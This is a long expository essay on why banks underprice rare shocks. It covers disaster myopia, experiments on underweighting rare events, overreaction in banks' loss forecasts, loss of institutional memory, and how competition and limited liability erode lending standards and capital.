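In *Why banks failed the stress test* (February 2009), Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, used British data to show how badly a calm period can mislead. He compared 1998 to 2007, which he called the Golden Decade, with much longer records. The standard deviation of economic growth (a measure of how widely it varies around its average) was 0.6 percentage points in the Golden Decade and 2.7 points in the record since 1857. For earnings growth, it was 0.5 points in the decade and 6.4 points in the long record.

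British regulators required banks to simulate a stress expected only once in 25 years. As of 2007, the worst economic growth in the previous 25 years was −1.4 percent, but the average one-in-25-year outcome over the full record was −3.8 percent. A bank could have followed the rule in good faith and still prepared for a recession less than half as deep as the longer history suggested.

Share prices were misleading in a subtler way, because their volatility was normal by the usual measure. The standard deviation of their monthly changes was 4.1 percent both in the Golden Decade and over roughly three centuries, so a risk manager who checked whether recent months had been about as volatile as usual would have found nothing wrong. But kurtosis, which measures how heavily extreme months figure in the data, was 3.8 in the decade and 62.3 in the long record.

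Haldane also asked how the three worst months on record would have looked to someone who took the Golden Decade as the norm. They were September and October 1720, when the South Sea Bubble burst, and October 1987. These months were 12.7, 6.9 and 6.5 standard deviations from the average, and he described all three as events one would expect only once in the lifetime of the universe. But the standard deviation was the same in both samples, so the months are just as many standard deviations from the average when measured against the long record. They look impossible because the calculation assumes that returns follow a bell curve. The calm decade contributed to this error because a bell curve looked much less wrong in its data.

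The mistake was largest for the rarest events. Haldane considered a firm that sold insurance against a fall in British share prices in mid-2007 and priced it using data from the Golden Decade. If the long record was the right guide, the firm would have charged about 45 percent too little for cover against any fall from the mid-2007 level, and nearly 90 percent too little for cover that paid out only after prices had halved. In another example, a firm sold a five-year contract in June 2007 that would pay out if shares fell by more than 40 percent. By early 2009, hedging that contract would have lost the firm about sixty times the income from selling it. Haldane attributed roughly half of this loss to the misjudged distribution.

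Haldane remarked that after a long enough calm, disaster myopia looks increasingly like rational Bayesian learning. He also suggested, half seriously, that ten years might be the threshold for risk managers, since the crises of 1987, 1998 and 2007 came about a decade apart. By the Bayesian calculation above, ten years is much too short to forget a danger, because it lowers the estimate only from 2 percent to 1.67 percent. A forecaster would have to start with almost no prior to forget that quickly, and many risk models came close to that. They needed large amounts of frequent data, which banks took from recent years. Ten years of daily prices give about 2,500 observations, which is plenty for estimating how prices move on an ordinary day but covers only ten years in which a crisis might have happened.

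Modelers in 2006 could reasonably have given the long British record less weight than the recent past, because it includes two world wars and a very different banking system. But giving it no weight amounts to being certain that the old dangers have gone. Banks' balance sheets also more than tripled during the calm, between October 1998 and June 2007, so even a steadier economy might not have made the banks safer.

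### Reading the odds and living with them

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, seems to contradict disaster myopia. Under the theory, people choose as if unlikely outcomes were more likely than they are. If bankers did the same, they would charge too much for the risk of a shock.

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues pointed out that people had read the exact odds in nearly all the experiments behind this finding. Outside the laboratory, people often have only their own experience to go on. The researchers had 100 students at the Technion in Haifa each make three of six choices between gambles. Half the students read a description of the odds. The other half saw two unlabeled buttons on a screen, and each click showed one outcome drawn at random from that button's gamble.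 They could click as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real money, at two cents a point.

The results of Hertwig and colleagues appear below, rearranged to show how many students chose the gamble with the rare outcome.

| Gamble with the rare outcome | Alternative | Rare outcome | Chose it after reading the odds | Chose it after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | Winning nothing (bad) | 36% | 88% |
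| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 for certain | Losing 32 (bad) | 36% | 72% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 4 (good) | 64% | 44% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 for certain | Losing nothing (good) | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | Winning 32 (good) | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 32 (good) | 64% | 12% |

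Students who had learned by sampling behaved as if the rare outcome were less likely than it was. They were much more willing to risk it when it was bad and less willing to bet on it when it was good. The difference between the groups was statistically significant in five of the six problems, all except the one with a 20 percent chance of winning 4.

The second row is the closest to a bank's position, since the students could accept a small certain loss or run a small risk of a large one. Of the 25 students who sampled, 12 had seen the loss of 32 less often than its odds implied. All 12 took the gamble, compared with only 6 of the other 13.

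Part of the explanation is that the students sampled very little, with a median of 15 clicks per problem, or about seven per button. In small samples, a rare event is more likely to turn up too seldom than too often. Across the six problems, 78 percent of the students saw the rare event less often than expected, as did the bank with twenty calm years.

Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that this sampling error accounts for the gap. Barron and Ursino argued in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (2013) that people underweight rare events even after sampling error is accounted for. If sampling error is the whole explanation, the students drew sensible conclusions from unlucky samples, and bankers mainly need longer records. But longer records won't be enough if people also discount what they have seen. One result in the original experiment is evidence that they do. The later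 half of a student's clicks predicted 75 percent of choices and the earlier half only 59 percent, although both halves were equally informative about the odds.

The students' rare events were far more common than a banking shock, with odds between one in five and one in forty, and the stakes were tiny. The experiment also measured choices, whereas Guttentag and Herring define disaster myopia as an error in the estimate. People can know the odds of an event and still act as if it were less likely. Even so, the experiment removes the apparent conflict with prospect theory, because nobody tells a banker the odds of the next shock. It also suggests that people in the same bank may disagree for the same reason that Hertwig and colleagues think doctors and parents disagree about vaccination. Parents read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a certain vaccine, while few doctors have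 seen one. Similarly, an analyst who has read the history of banking crises may worry more than a loan officer who has made good loans for twenty years.

### Overreaction to good news

Other economists attribute the optimism of a boom more to what lenders have just seen than to how long ago the last disaster was. They start from the representativeness heuristic, which Kahneman and Tversky described in 1972. People who use it judge how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. When they make forecasts, they expect the future to resemble the present more than it will.

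Nicola Gennaioli, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny built a theory of neglected risks, in which investors ignore some unlikely bad outcomes entirely. Banks then sell these investors securities that look safe only because nobody considers the cases in which they would fail. When news reminds investors of those cases, they rush to sell, even if the news is modest.

Gennaioli and Shleifer later worked with Pedro Bordalo on a more general version called diagnostic expectations. People in this theory move their forecasts in the right direction when news arrives, but too far:

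distorted forecast = sound forecast + θ × (sound forecast − sound forecast before the news)

The number θ measures the overreaction and is zero for a rational forecaster. Suppose a bank expects to lose 1 percent of its loans next year, and good news justifies lowering this to 0.8 percent. With θ = 1, the bank lowers it to 0.6 percent. Losses then average 0.8 percent, and the extra 0.2 percentage points look like bad luck to the bank but were predictable from the size of its revision.

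Diagnostic expectations and disaster myopia make different predictions about a long, uneventful calm. Under disaster myopia, the estimate keeps falling as the last shock recedes. With diagnostic expectations, overoptimism depends on continuing good news and fades when conditions merely stay good, because one more calm year is hardly news. In the Bayesian example, the tenth calm year lowers the estimate from 1.69 percent to 1.67, and a manager with θ = 1 would lower it to about 1.64. Serious neglect of a shock would require more striking news, such as a run of rapidly rising house prices.

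Bhojraj and colleagues tested for overreaction using confidential forecasts that 22 large American banks sent to their regulators between 2014 and 2022. Each bank forecast its net charge-offs for each of the next nine quarters, under the economic conditions it considered most likely. A year later it made new forecasts, some for the same quarters, so the researchers could compare each revision with the new forecast's error against actual losses. If a bank forecasts rationally, the two should be unrelated.

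Banks' revisions to their loss forecasts were strongly related to their later forecast errors. For each percentage point by which a bank raised its forecast, actual losses tended to fall about 0.54 points further below the new forecast, so roughly half of a typical revision was overreaction. Studies of stock analysts and professional economic forecasters usually find values between 0.3 and 0.7. The pattern was generally stronger for more distant quarters, and it also appeared in the banks' forecasts of local house prices. Overreaction in the house-price forecasts was 22 to 28 percent greater in the cities where a bank had the most branches, so familiarity with a market did not prevent it.

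Random noise could produce a similar pattern, because a forecast that is too high by accident creates both an upward revision and an error in the opposite direction. To rule this out, Bhojraj and colleagues compared the errors for one quarter with the revisions for a neighboring quarter. The relation disappeared for forecasts one or two quarters ahead but remained for those three to five quarters ahead. The overreaction also affected the money banks set aside for bad loans, mainly at banks that had adopted the newer American accounting standard, which requires them to provide for losses over the whole life of a loan.

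This is good evidence that large banks overreact to news, despite their models and the regulators who examine them, but much weaker evidence for disaster myopia. Average forecasts were too pessimistic in every year of the sample, including the calm years before the pandemic, when disaster myopia should have made lenders complacent. The forecasts also covered ordinary losses under likely conditions, so a bank could have predicted those losses perfectly and still ignored the chance of a shock.

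Falato and Xiao (2022), in *Expectations and Credit Slumps*, also found too much pessimism after 2008, using the Federal Reserve's survey of senior loan officers. Since 2004 the survey has included questions about whether the officers expect their banks' loans to perform better or worse over the coming year. Falato and Xiao compared the answers from 2005 to 2020 with how the loans performed. A bank that was too pessimistic in one year tended to be so again in the next two, and the errors were more persistent at large banks. Banks that had been too pessimistic also lent less later.

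Guttentag and Herring's account predicts lasting pessimism after a crisis. It is less clear how this pessimism fits with the overreaction that Bhojraj and colleagues found, because Falato and Xiao interpret their own results as a sign that banks are slow to take in news. Perhaps banks overreact to news about distant quarters while their general pessimism fades slowly, but neither study shows this. Banks in the survey were also told to assume that the economy would develop as most forecasters expected, so their answers leave out most of what they might believe about a shock. Neither dataset covers a long calm before a crisis, which is the part of the cycle that matters most for disaster myopia.

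### Institutional memory

In all the accounts so far, someone's estimate of risk changes. A bank can also become worse at lending while its official estimate stays the same, if it loses its institutional memory, the working knowledge of past failures held by its staff and built into its procedures.

Berger and Udell trace this loss to loan officers. After a wave of bad loans, the officers who dealt with them know which borrowers failed, which covenants gave early warning and which collateral proved worthless. Over the years, some of them leave or are promoted, and the bank hires people who have never seen a loan portfolio go bad. Those who remain get out of practice. The officers then find it harder to tell weak borrowers from strong ones, and they approve loans they would once have refused. The bank departments that review loan officers' work judge them largely by how many of their loans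 went bad, and in good times too few loans go bad for this to be a useful measure.

Forgetting can reduce the estimated risk of a shock to zero, which Bayesian learning cannot do. The manager with the Gamma(1, 50) prior acts as if remembering one shock in fifty years, so the estimate stays above zero however long the calm lasts. But if the people who remember the shock retire and their successors count only what they have seen themselves, the estimate after twenty calm years is zero.

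Berger and Udell tested the idea with data on American banks from 1980 to 2000. For each bank in each year, they counted the years since its last "bust", defined as the point in the current year and the previous ten when it had set aside the most for bad loans relative to its total lending. They then checked whether banks lent more freely as this number grew, controlling for the bank's health and size, local and national economic growth, and lasting differences between banks. In some tests they also removed effects common to all banks in a given year, so that the result depended on comparing banks at different points in their own cycles.

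The clearest results came from more than 200,000 observations of loan growth. In a typical estimate, each additional year since the bust raised the yearly growth of a bank's business loans by 0.53 percentage points. After five years, that adds 2.65 points to yearly growth, compared with an average growth rate of 6.52 percent. The effect appeared at banks of every size and in both decades.

The evidence from interest rates is less consistent. Berger and Udell examined more than two million loans and measured how far the interest rate on each exceeded the rate on comparable government debt. At banks with less than $1 billion in assets, this premium fell by up to about 0.05 percentage points a year after a bust, or a quarter of a point over five years. At larger banks it hardly changed. Their senior managers, who answered the Federal Reserve's survey during the 1990s, reported no tendency to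 ease standards as time passed. They may not have known what their loan officers were doing, or they may have charged some groups of borrowers more to make up for it. Some evidence from an earlier version of the survey also suggests that banks were reluctant to admit to their regulator that they had eased.

The loan-growth result is solid, but it does not show that forgetting was the cause. Berger and Udell did not measure the skill or experience of loan officers, and a bank whose managers had simply grown more optimistic would also have lent more. The tests that removed yearly changes common to all banks do favor an explanation based on each bank's own history, since they would also remove the effect of a mood shared by the whole industry. A "bust" in this study is also only a bank's worst year in eleven, which may have been quite mild. The results therefore describe how banks respond to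 ordinary bad years, and applying them to a severe shock requires assuming that the memory of it fades in a similar way.

Senior managers might also notice the decline and let it continue. They could raise rates for whole classes of borrowers or take away loan officers' authority to approve loans, but these measures would drive away good customers too. Berger and Udell suggest that some banks may find it more profitable to accept a few bad loans during the boom and wait for the next bust to show which officers are skilled. They recommend that banks that would rather not wait give junior officers more work on failing loans and put experienced officers in charge of loans that have been trouble-free for a long time.

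## How competition makes careful lenders match careless ones

A bank with experienced loan officers still has to compete with banks that have lost theirs. Guttentag and Herring argued that a bank cannot keep charging borrowers for the risk of a shock when its rivals charge nothing for it. If they are right, a whole banking system can behave as if shocks were impossible even though many people in it know they can happen.

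The argument depends on three premises. Lenders disagree about how likely a shock is, borrowers take the cheapest loan they can find, and shocks are too rare to drive out careless lenders before those lenders take the careful ones' customers. If all three are true, a careful lender has to match the careless ones or shrink.

### Why the most optimistic lender gets the loan

Lenders are bound to disagree about shocks, because even people who follow Bayes' rule reach different estimates if they start from different priors. Suppose five banks face the shock from the earlier example, which destroys 30 of every 100 loans. They put its yearly chance at 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 percent, so the shock premiums they consider fair are 0.3, 0.45, 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9 percentage points. The true chance is 2 percent, which is also the average of their estimates. If the banks are otherwise alike, the one with the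 lowest estimate can win the borrower by charging slightly less than 0.45 points, the premium its closest rival considers fair. The borrower therefore pays at least a quarter less than the correct premium of 0.6 points, even though the banks as a group are unbiased. Disaster myopia makes this worse by lowering all five estimates.

Gorton and He describe a 1990 model by the economist Thorsten Broecker in which each bank tests its applicants imperfectly. The more banks there are, the more likely a bad borrower is to pass at least one test. If each test wrongly passes a bad borrower 20 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, a bad borrower who applies to one bank has a 20 percent chance of getting a loan. With five banks the chance is 67 percent, and with ten it is 89 percent. Economists call this the winner's curse because the bank that wins the customer tends to be the one that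 made the largest mistake.

A sensible bank would allow for the winner's curse and worry when it won a lot of business. But if the risk was of a rare shock, the bank might wait decades to find out whether it had won customers because it was efficient or because it had underestimated that risk.

Pessimists also have few ways to correct the price. Someone who thinks a share is too expensive can sell it short, which means borrowing the share, selling it and hoping to buy it back for less. Commercial real estate has no organized market for short selling, according to an article in Wharton's online journal, Knowledge at Wharton, about Herring's research with Susan Wachter on property booms. A bank that thinks offices are overpriced can refuse to lend against them, but then another bank makes the loan.

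Borrowers have good reason to take the cheapest loan. A company that borrows $10 million saves $60,000 a year if it avoids a premium of 0.6 percentage points. It has little reason to ask how its bank can lend so cheaply, because it already has the bank's money, whereas an uninsured depositor might lose money if the bank failed. Some borrowers stay with a bank that knows them well, particularly small firms that would have trouble explaining their business to a new one, so a careful bank would probably lose its customers gradually.

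Lenders compete on lending standards as well as interest rates. A bank that requires a 20 percent deposit on a house will lose every buyer who has saved only 5 percent, whatever rate it offers.

### The price of caution

Suppose the simplified bank wants a profit of 1 on its 100 of loans, after covering its depositors, staff and ordinary losses. A careful bank has to add the fair shock premium of 0.6 points, so it charges 1.6 points above its costs. A myopic rival with the same costs and profit target leaves out the premium and charges 1 point.

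If the careful bank matches its rival, it earns 1 in every calm year, a 12.5 percent return on its capital of 8, and its accounts are identical to the rival's. Averaged over calm years and shocks, each bank earns only 0.4 a year, or 5 percent of its capital, assuming it bears all the losses itself.

If the careful bank keeps charging 1.6 points and loses a tenth of its remaining loans each year, it will have 35 of its 100 loans left after ten years. The chance that no shock occurs in those ten years is about 82 percent (0.98¹⁰). The chance that a shock has occurred would not pass 50 percent until year 35, when the bank would have fewer than 3 loans left. Guttentag and Herring therefore gave little weight to the usual argument that markets punish people who get probabilities wrong.

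Some evidence suggests that banks under competitive pressure charge less for risks they recognize. In *Risk-based pricing in competitive lending markets*, Müller, Juelsrud and Andersen used banks' private estimates of how likely each corporate borrower was to default. They found that more competition made interest rates less sensitive to these estimates. Banks charged risky borrowers a smaller premium without changing their view of who was risky. The effect was larger in parts of the market where some lenders knew much more than others.

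This is close to what the argument predicts for a careful lender. But it concerns the chance that a single company defaults, and banks have far better information about that than about a shock. It also adds to the doubt about Sebastian Edwards's method of inferring lenders' beliefs from the interest rates on loans to Latin America.

### How entry thins margins and then capital

Even after a careful bank gives up its shock premium, it can face competition from new lenders. In a calm year, lenders appear to earn 12.5 percent on their capital, although the true long-run figure is 5 percent. Outsiders who, like the careless banks, expect the higher return to last will want to start lending too, and they then compete for the same borrowers.

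Financial institutions could easily enter international lending. Guttentag and Herring report that between 1973 and 1980 an average of 66 a year joined the Euroloan market, in which banks lend a currency outside its home country, such as dollars from London. Market observers thought that at most two hundred banks traded deposits with each other across borders in 1973, and well over a thousand in 1982.

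Spreads on international loans narrowed during the 1970s. In the Group of 30's 1982 survey, 70 percent of the banks rated "aggressive pricing by lenders seeking to enter new markets" as a very important source of pressure on spreads. This fits the argument that competition makes careful lenders match careless ones, but established banks would naturally blame newcomers. The newcomers also need not have been myopic, since they might have had cheaper funds or been willing to lose money for a few years to gain customers.

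Guttentag and Herring saw how banks could maintain their returns on capital as spreads narrowed. If profit on 100 of loans falls from 1 to 0.5, the return of a bank with capital of 8 falls from 12.5 to 6.25 percent. The bank can restore its return by cutting its capital to 4, paying the other 4 to shareholders and replacing it with deposits (the example ignores the interest on these). Or it can keep its capital of 8 and double its loans to 200, which adds to the supply of credit and narrows spreads further. The table below shows the process over two rounds of entry, each of which halves the profit.

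| Stage | Profit on 100 of loans in a calm year | Capital | Return in a calm year | Long-run average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before entry | 1.00 | 8 | 12.5% | 0.40 |
| After entry | 0.50 | 8 | 6.25% | −0.10 |
| After cutting capital | 0.50 | 4 | 12.5% | −0.10 |
| After more entry | 0.25 | 4 | 6.25% | −0.35 |
| After cutting capital again | 0.25 | 2 | 12.5% | −0.35 |

The last column subtracts the 0.6 a year that shocks cost on average. After the first round of entry, the loans lose money in the long run, although the bank reports a profit in every calm year. Someone looking only at the return on capital would see 12.5 percent at the start, in the middle and at the end.

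A loss of 30 would destroy the bank whether it had capital of 8 or 2. But by neglecting that rare shock, the bank has also become vulnerable to bad recessions, which are fairly common. It could have survived a recession that cost it 3 before entry began, when its capital was 8, but it would fail with capital of 2.

Banks can make a similar saving on liquidity, the cash and easily sold assets they keep in case depositors withdraw. Suppose 10 of the bank's 100 is in government bonds that earn 1 percentage point less than loans. The bonds cost it 0.1 a year in lost income, a fifth of its profit once profit has fallen to 0.5. The bank can recover the 0.1 by selling the bonds, lending the proceeds and planning to borrow whenever it needs cash, but it then depends on other lenders' confidence. According to Guttentag and Herring, competition then erodes this gain as well, until every major bank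 has to risk a sudden loss of funding to earn a normal return.

Managers can justify each reduction in capital by pointing to rivals who have already made it. Once most lenders hold little capital, the market prices loans on that basis. A bank that still holds twice as much capital as its rivals then earns half their return on it, and must explain the difference to its shareholders. Minimum capital rules can stop this process if they apply to all competitors and cover the risks that banks actually take.

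### When the last careful banks give in

In *The Anatomy of Non-recourse Lending*, Pavlov and Wachter (2004) built a model in which careful lenders resist matching careless ones for a while, then all do so together. If a borrower stops paying a non-recourse mortgage, the lender can take the house but has no claim on the borrower's other property. The borrower therefore has an option to hand over the house instead of repaying the debt, which is worth using if the house's price falls far enough. A careful lender adds the value of this option, *v*, to the cost of the loan.

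Everyone in the model judges *v* correctly, but some managers leave it out because they gain from good years and do not expect to suffer much from a crash. Each bank that leaves out the option lends more and pushes down the market interest rate, so banks that still count the option lend less.

The algebra is simplest if total borrowing does not depend on the interest rate. Let *m* be the number of banks and *K* the number that leave out the option. If each bank makes 1 unit of loans when all price correctly, then a careful bank makes

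y = 1 − Kv/(2m)

when *K* banks do not. Its profit in a good year is y² + vy − 1. When *K* is zero this equals *v*, which is just enough to pay for the bad years. As *K* rises, the profit falls, and eventually the careful bank loses money even in good years. Its manager then faces certain dismissal, and can postpone this by underpricing until the next crash. At that point all the remaining banks switch, however long their managers' horizons.

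Setting the profit to zero gives the share of banks that must be underpricing before this happens:

K/m = (2 + v − √(v² + 4))/v

In the model's units, deposits cost a bank 2 when every bank prices correctly. If the option is worth a tenth of that (v = 0.2), the tipping point comes when 95 percent of banks underprice. If it is worth half the cost of deposits (v = 1), the tipping point is 76 percent. Competition therefore forces only the last few banks to switch. With v = 0.2 and half the banks underpricing, a careful bank still does 95 percent of its normal lending, because a bank's funding costs rise with its size in the model, which stops careless banks from taking over the whole market.

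Most of the deterioration has to come from banks that choose to underprice before anyone forces them to. Pavlov and Wachter assume that a crash exposes every manager who underprices and that banks replace them with people who have long horizons. Each calm year then shortens every manager's horizon by a year, so the number of underpricers grows steadily. The published version of their paper, *The Inevitability of Market-Wide Underpriced Risk* (2006), calls the resulting race to the bottom inevitable, given enough time. But real managers retire and change jobs at different times, and if banks replaced a few of them every year, there would be no reason to expect the average horizon to shrink.

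Disaster myopia could fill this gap. If estimates of *v* fall during the calm, more banks will leave it out each year even if their managers' horizons don't change. The banks that still estimate *v* correctly will face the same calculation as before.

The model predicts that the gap between loan and deposit rates narrows as property prices rise, and that lenders lose more in a crash the longer it has been since the last one. Pavlov and Wachter acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same patterns.

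Studies of the American mortgage market before 2008 disagree on whether lenders and insurers underpriced the risk of default. Kahn and Kay (2019), in *The Impact of Credit Risk Mispricing on Mortgage Lending*, found that premiums for mortgage insurance, which pays the lender if a borrower defaults, did not vary before 2008 between loans with very different risks. This looks like too little competition, because an insurer could have won the safest borrowers by offering them a discount. Krainer, LeRoy and O (2009), in *Mortgage Default and Mortgage Valuation*, fitted a model to Californian mortgages and found that interest rates on loans with small deposits included about the right premium for default, with no strong evidence of systematic underpricing. Their result depends on which assumptions about house prices count as reasonable, and an economist who based those assumptions on a calm period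 could make the same mistake as the lenders.

### How standards can fall when nobody is mistaken

Competition can also loosen lending standards even when banks judge the risk of shocks correctly. In *Lending Booms and Lending Standards*, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez (2006) consider banks that can't tell whether an unfamiliar applicant is new to borrowing or was refused by another bank that knew more about them. Requiring collateral helps, because people who expect to default don't want to pledge their house. But good borrowers also dislike pledging collateral, so a rival bank can attract them by not requiring it.

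In a boom, many people and firms apply for credit for the first time, so applicants whom other banks have rejected make up a smaller share of the total. Suppose 2 percent of new applicants would default on a loan, compared with 20 percent of rejected ones. A bank that lends to 100 new applicants and 50 rejected ones can expect 12 defaults among the 150, or 8 percent. If the number of new applicants rises to 400, it can expect 18 defaults among 450, or 4 percent. A bank that can afford losses on 5 percent of its loans will require collateral in the first case but not in the second. Without the requirement, it lends to 50 weak borrowers whom it would otherwise have deterred.

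The bank in this example has estimated everything correctly. Dell'Ariccia and Marquez find that when banks loosen standards in this way, their loans get worse, their profits fall, total credit grows, and a financial crisis becomes more likely. But the total gains to borrowers and lenders rise because good borrowers no longer have to go through costly screening, so a regulator who forced standards back up would do some harm as well as good. They offer the model as an explanation of why a lending boom and then a banking crisis followed financial liberalization in many emerging markets.

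Martin Ruckes, in a model published in 2004, reached a similar result from the cost of checking borrowers. When the economy improves, fewer applicants are likely to default, so a check finds fewer bad ones and may no longer be worth its cost. Gorton and He give a formula that can illustrate this, although they hold the quality of applicants fixed in their own work. Let λ be the share of bad applicants, and let *p*₍g₎ and *p*₍b₎ be the chances that a good and a bad borrower repay. Competing banks can settle into checking nobody if a check costs at least

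λ(1 − λ)(p₍g₎ − p₍b₎) / (λp₍b₎ + (1 − λ)p₍g₎)

of the amount lent. Suppose good borrowers repay 95 percent of the time and bad ones 50 percent. When half the applicants are bad, the threshold is 15.5 percent of the loan. It falls to 4.5 percent when one applicant in ten is bad, and to 0.9 percent when one in fifty is. It is also low, at 1.7 percent, when 98 percent of applicants are bad, since there are hardly any good ones to find. Ruckes likewise found that banks check most when prospects are middling and least when they are very good or very poor.

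In good times, no bank in Ruckes's model knows much more about applicants than its rivals do, so banks can compete only on price, and weaker borrowers get loans. When the outlook worsens, price competition eases and standards tighten sharply.

Disaster myopia can make these effects stronger. A bank that leaves shocks out of its estimates will underestimate how many of its applicants are bad and stop checking them too early. But falling standards in a boom are weak evidence of myopia, because banks in the models knowingly accept weaker borrowers and expect some of them to default. A better test is whether the later losses surprised the banks, since a myopic bank does not expect the shock.

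In Gorton and He's theory, loose standards are a sign of weak competition. Banks tacitly agree to charge high interest rates and not to spend money on checking applicants. A bank can cheat by secretly checking applicants and taking the best borrowers, which leaves its rivals with the worst. To detect this, the banks compare loan results. When one bank's results diverge from the others', they suspect cheating and all start checking, so some borrowers who used to get loans no longer can. Standards loosen again when the banks return to their tacit agreement. Gorton and He found that gaps in performance among the 200 largest American banks helped predict when banks would report tighter standards.

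Caution can also spread between banks. Fishman, Parker and Straub (2020), in *A Dynamic Theory of Lending Standards*, point out that a bank with strict standards leaves rejected applicants in the pool, which makes the pool worse and gives every bank more reason to be strict. A market can therefore stay strict or lax for a long time because of how it started, and a careful lender may influence its rivals more than Guttentag and Herring's argument suggests.

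The number of banks in an area is a poor guide to how strongly they compete for loans. According to *Screening, Bidding, and the Loan Market Tightness*, new and small American businesses find loans cheaper and easier to get in areas where a few banks dominate. The paper attributes this to the winner's curse. Where checking borrowers is cheap, an extra competitor can make banks so much less willing to check that fewer of them bid for each loan, and borrowers pay more. Where checking is expensive, the theory predicts the opposite.

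### Can a careful lender shrink and wait?

A bank can survive without matching its rivals. It can make fewer loans, return spare capital to its shareholders and wait. When the shock comes, it will still have money to lend, and in Herring's account the surviving lenders will then raise their premiums sharply.

On paper, shrinking is a good deal for patient owners. Suppose the careful bank has shrunk to 35 of loans and kept its capital at 8 percent of them, or 2.8. It earns 1.6 points on its loans in a calm year. After setting aside 0.6 points for shocks, it makes 12.5 percent on its capital in the long run, compared with 5 percent for the rival that charges nothing for shocks. The owners have also got back 5.2 of capital, which they can invest elsewhere.

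The main flaw in this plan is that some of the bank's costs are fixed. If branches, computers and staff cost 1.5 a year whatever the bank's size, they equal 1.5% of its loans when it has lent 100, but 4.3% when it has lent 35. That is more than a typical American bank's net interest margin, which is about 3.3%. To shrink that far, the bank would have to close branches and dismiss loan officers it will want back after the shock. It may also lose touch with the borrowers it turns away.

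Owners also have to tolerate years of falling market share. Falato, Favara and Scharfstein (2018), in *Bank Risk-Taking and the Real Economy*, compared publicly traded American banks with privately held ones during the housing boom. The publicly traded banks expanded mortgage lending and relaxed standards much more, especially if their chief executives focused on the short term. Both groups were lending in the same boom, so competition cannot have forced every bank to loosen its standards equally. Whether a bank had room to hold back seems to have depended partly on who owned it.

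Wells Fargo, a large, publicly traded bank, held back in part of its business. In December 2007 its chairman, Dick Kovacevich, condemned mortgages that required little or no proof of income. Lashinsky (2007), in *Wells Fargo*, reports his claim that the bank lost market share by avoiding such loans. Lashinsky, a *Fortune* journalist and Wells Fargo customer, had found the bank's offer not remotely competitive when shopping for a mortgage in 2004. In its *2007 annual report*, Wells Fargo told shareholders that lenders had not been earning enough for the risk they took, and that credit spreads had been at record lows.

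Wells Fargo was less careful than this suggests. Kovacevich also admitted to mistakes in its home-equity loans, which let people borrow against a house they already own. Calculated Risk (2007) noted in *Wells Fargo and Co-issue Loans* that most sources ranked the bank as the largest subprime lender of 2006, with $83 billion of loans to borrowers with weak credit. That figure included "co-issue" loans, which Wells Fargo had not originated itself. After it stopped counting them, its reported subprime lending fell from $23 billion in the third quarter of 2006 to $7.4 billion in the fourth.

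Wells Fargo matched its rivals in some kinds of lending and gave up customers in others. A bank with several businesses can turn customers away because profits elsewhere cover its fixed costs while it waits. A lender that only makes mortgages would find this much harder. The case is weak evidence of what anyone foresaw, since the explanations of the bank's caution, from Kovacevich and in the annual report, came only after the market had collapsed.

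### Competition and the stability of banks

Economists have long disagreed about whether competition makes banks riskier in general. In 1990, Michael Keeley made the best-known case that it does. A bank that expects many years of good profits would lose them if it failed, and economists call the value of those profits its franchise value. Competition reduces that value, so the bank has less reason to be careful. Keeley found that American banks took more risk when deregulation exposed them to more competition.

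Gan (2004), in *Banking market structure and financial stability*, separates this argument into two claims that must both be true: competition lowers franchise value, and lower franchise value leads to more risk. Gan tested them on thrifts, which are banks that specialize in mortgages, during the Texas property crisis of the 1980s. Such a crisis helps test the second claim because it is an outside shock to all the thrifts in a region, so researchers can compare how those with more and less to lose respond. Müller and colleagues' results also support the second claim. In their data, the weaker link between risk and interest rates under competition came mainly from banks with low franchise value.

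John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló argued in 2005 that this reasoning leaves out how borrowers respond. If competition lowers interest rates, borrowers keep more of their profits and have less reason to take risks. Suppose a firm borrows 100 and can choose between a safe project that pays 115 and a risky one that pays 122 half the time and nothing otherwise. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the safe project leaves the firm with 10 and the risky one leaves it with 8.5 on average, so it chooses the safe one. At 10 percent, the safe project leaves 5 and the risky one 6, so the firm chooses the risky one, and the bank can end up with a worse loan because it charged more.

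Lower interest rates also reduce the bank's income from borrowers who repay, which it needs to absorb the losses on those who don't. Which effect is larger depends on how freely borrowers can change their projects and how thin the bank's margin already is. It may also depend on why competition increased. Technology that lets banks assess distant borrowers as easily as local ones brings more rivals into each town, but technology that makes all checks cheaper can leave banks both more profitable and safer.

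Boyd and De Nicoló's mechanism, in which lower interest rates encourage firms to choose safer projects, probably gives little protection against a shock. A firm has no control over whether its country runs out of dollars or house prices fall everywhere. Its interest rate may also be low because its bank has stopped charging for the risk of such a shock.

Franchise value may not help much either, because it discourages a bank only from taking risks its managers can see. If they believe the chance of a shock is zero, they will see no threat to the franchise, however valuable it is.

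## Loosening standards without misjudging the risk

A bank's owners can know the exact chance of a shock and still charge too little for it, because most of the loss falls on other people. Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose what they invested but don't have to pay the bank's remaining debts. When the shock destroys 30 of the simplified bank's loans, its owners lose their 8 of capital, and its depositors, or whoever insures them, lose the other 22.

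If the shock has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, it costs the owners an average of 0.16 a year and everyone else 0.44, which add up to the full shock premium of 0.6 points. Owners who judge the risk correctly but care only about their own money will ask for a premium of only 0.16 points. Economists use the term moral hazard for taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss.

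Limited liability can therefore account for up to 0.44 points of underpricing. If the bank charges less than 0.16, it is neglecting even its owners' share of the loss, so disaster myopia or a conflict between its owners and managers must be part of the explanation. An outsider can easily mistake limited liability for myopia. Someone who saw a premium of 0.16 and assumed that the owners bore the whole loss would conclude that the owners put the chance of a shock at about 0.5 percent, when they actually put it at 2 percent.

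### When limited liability matters

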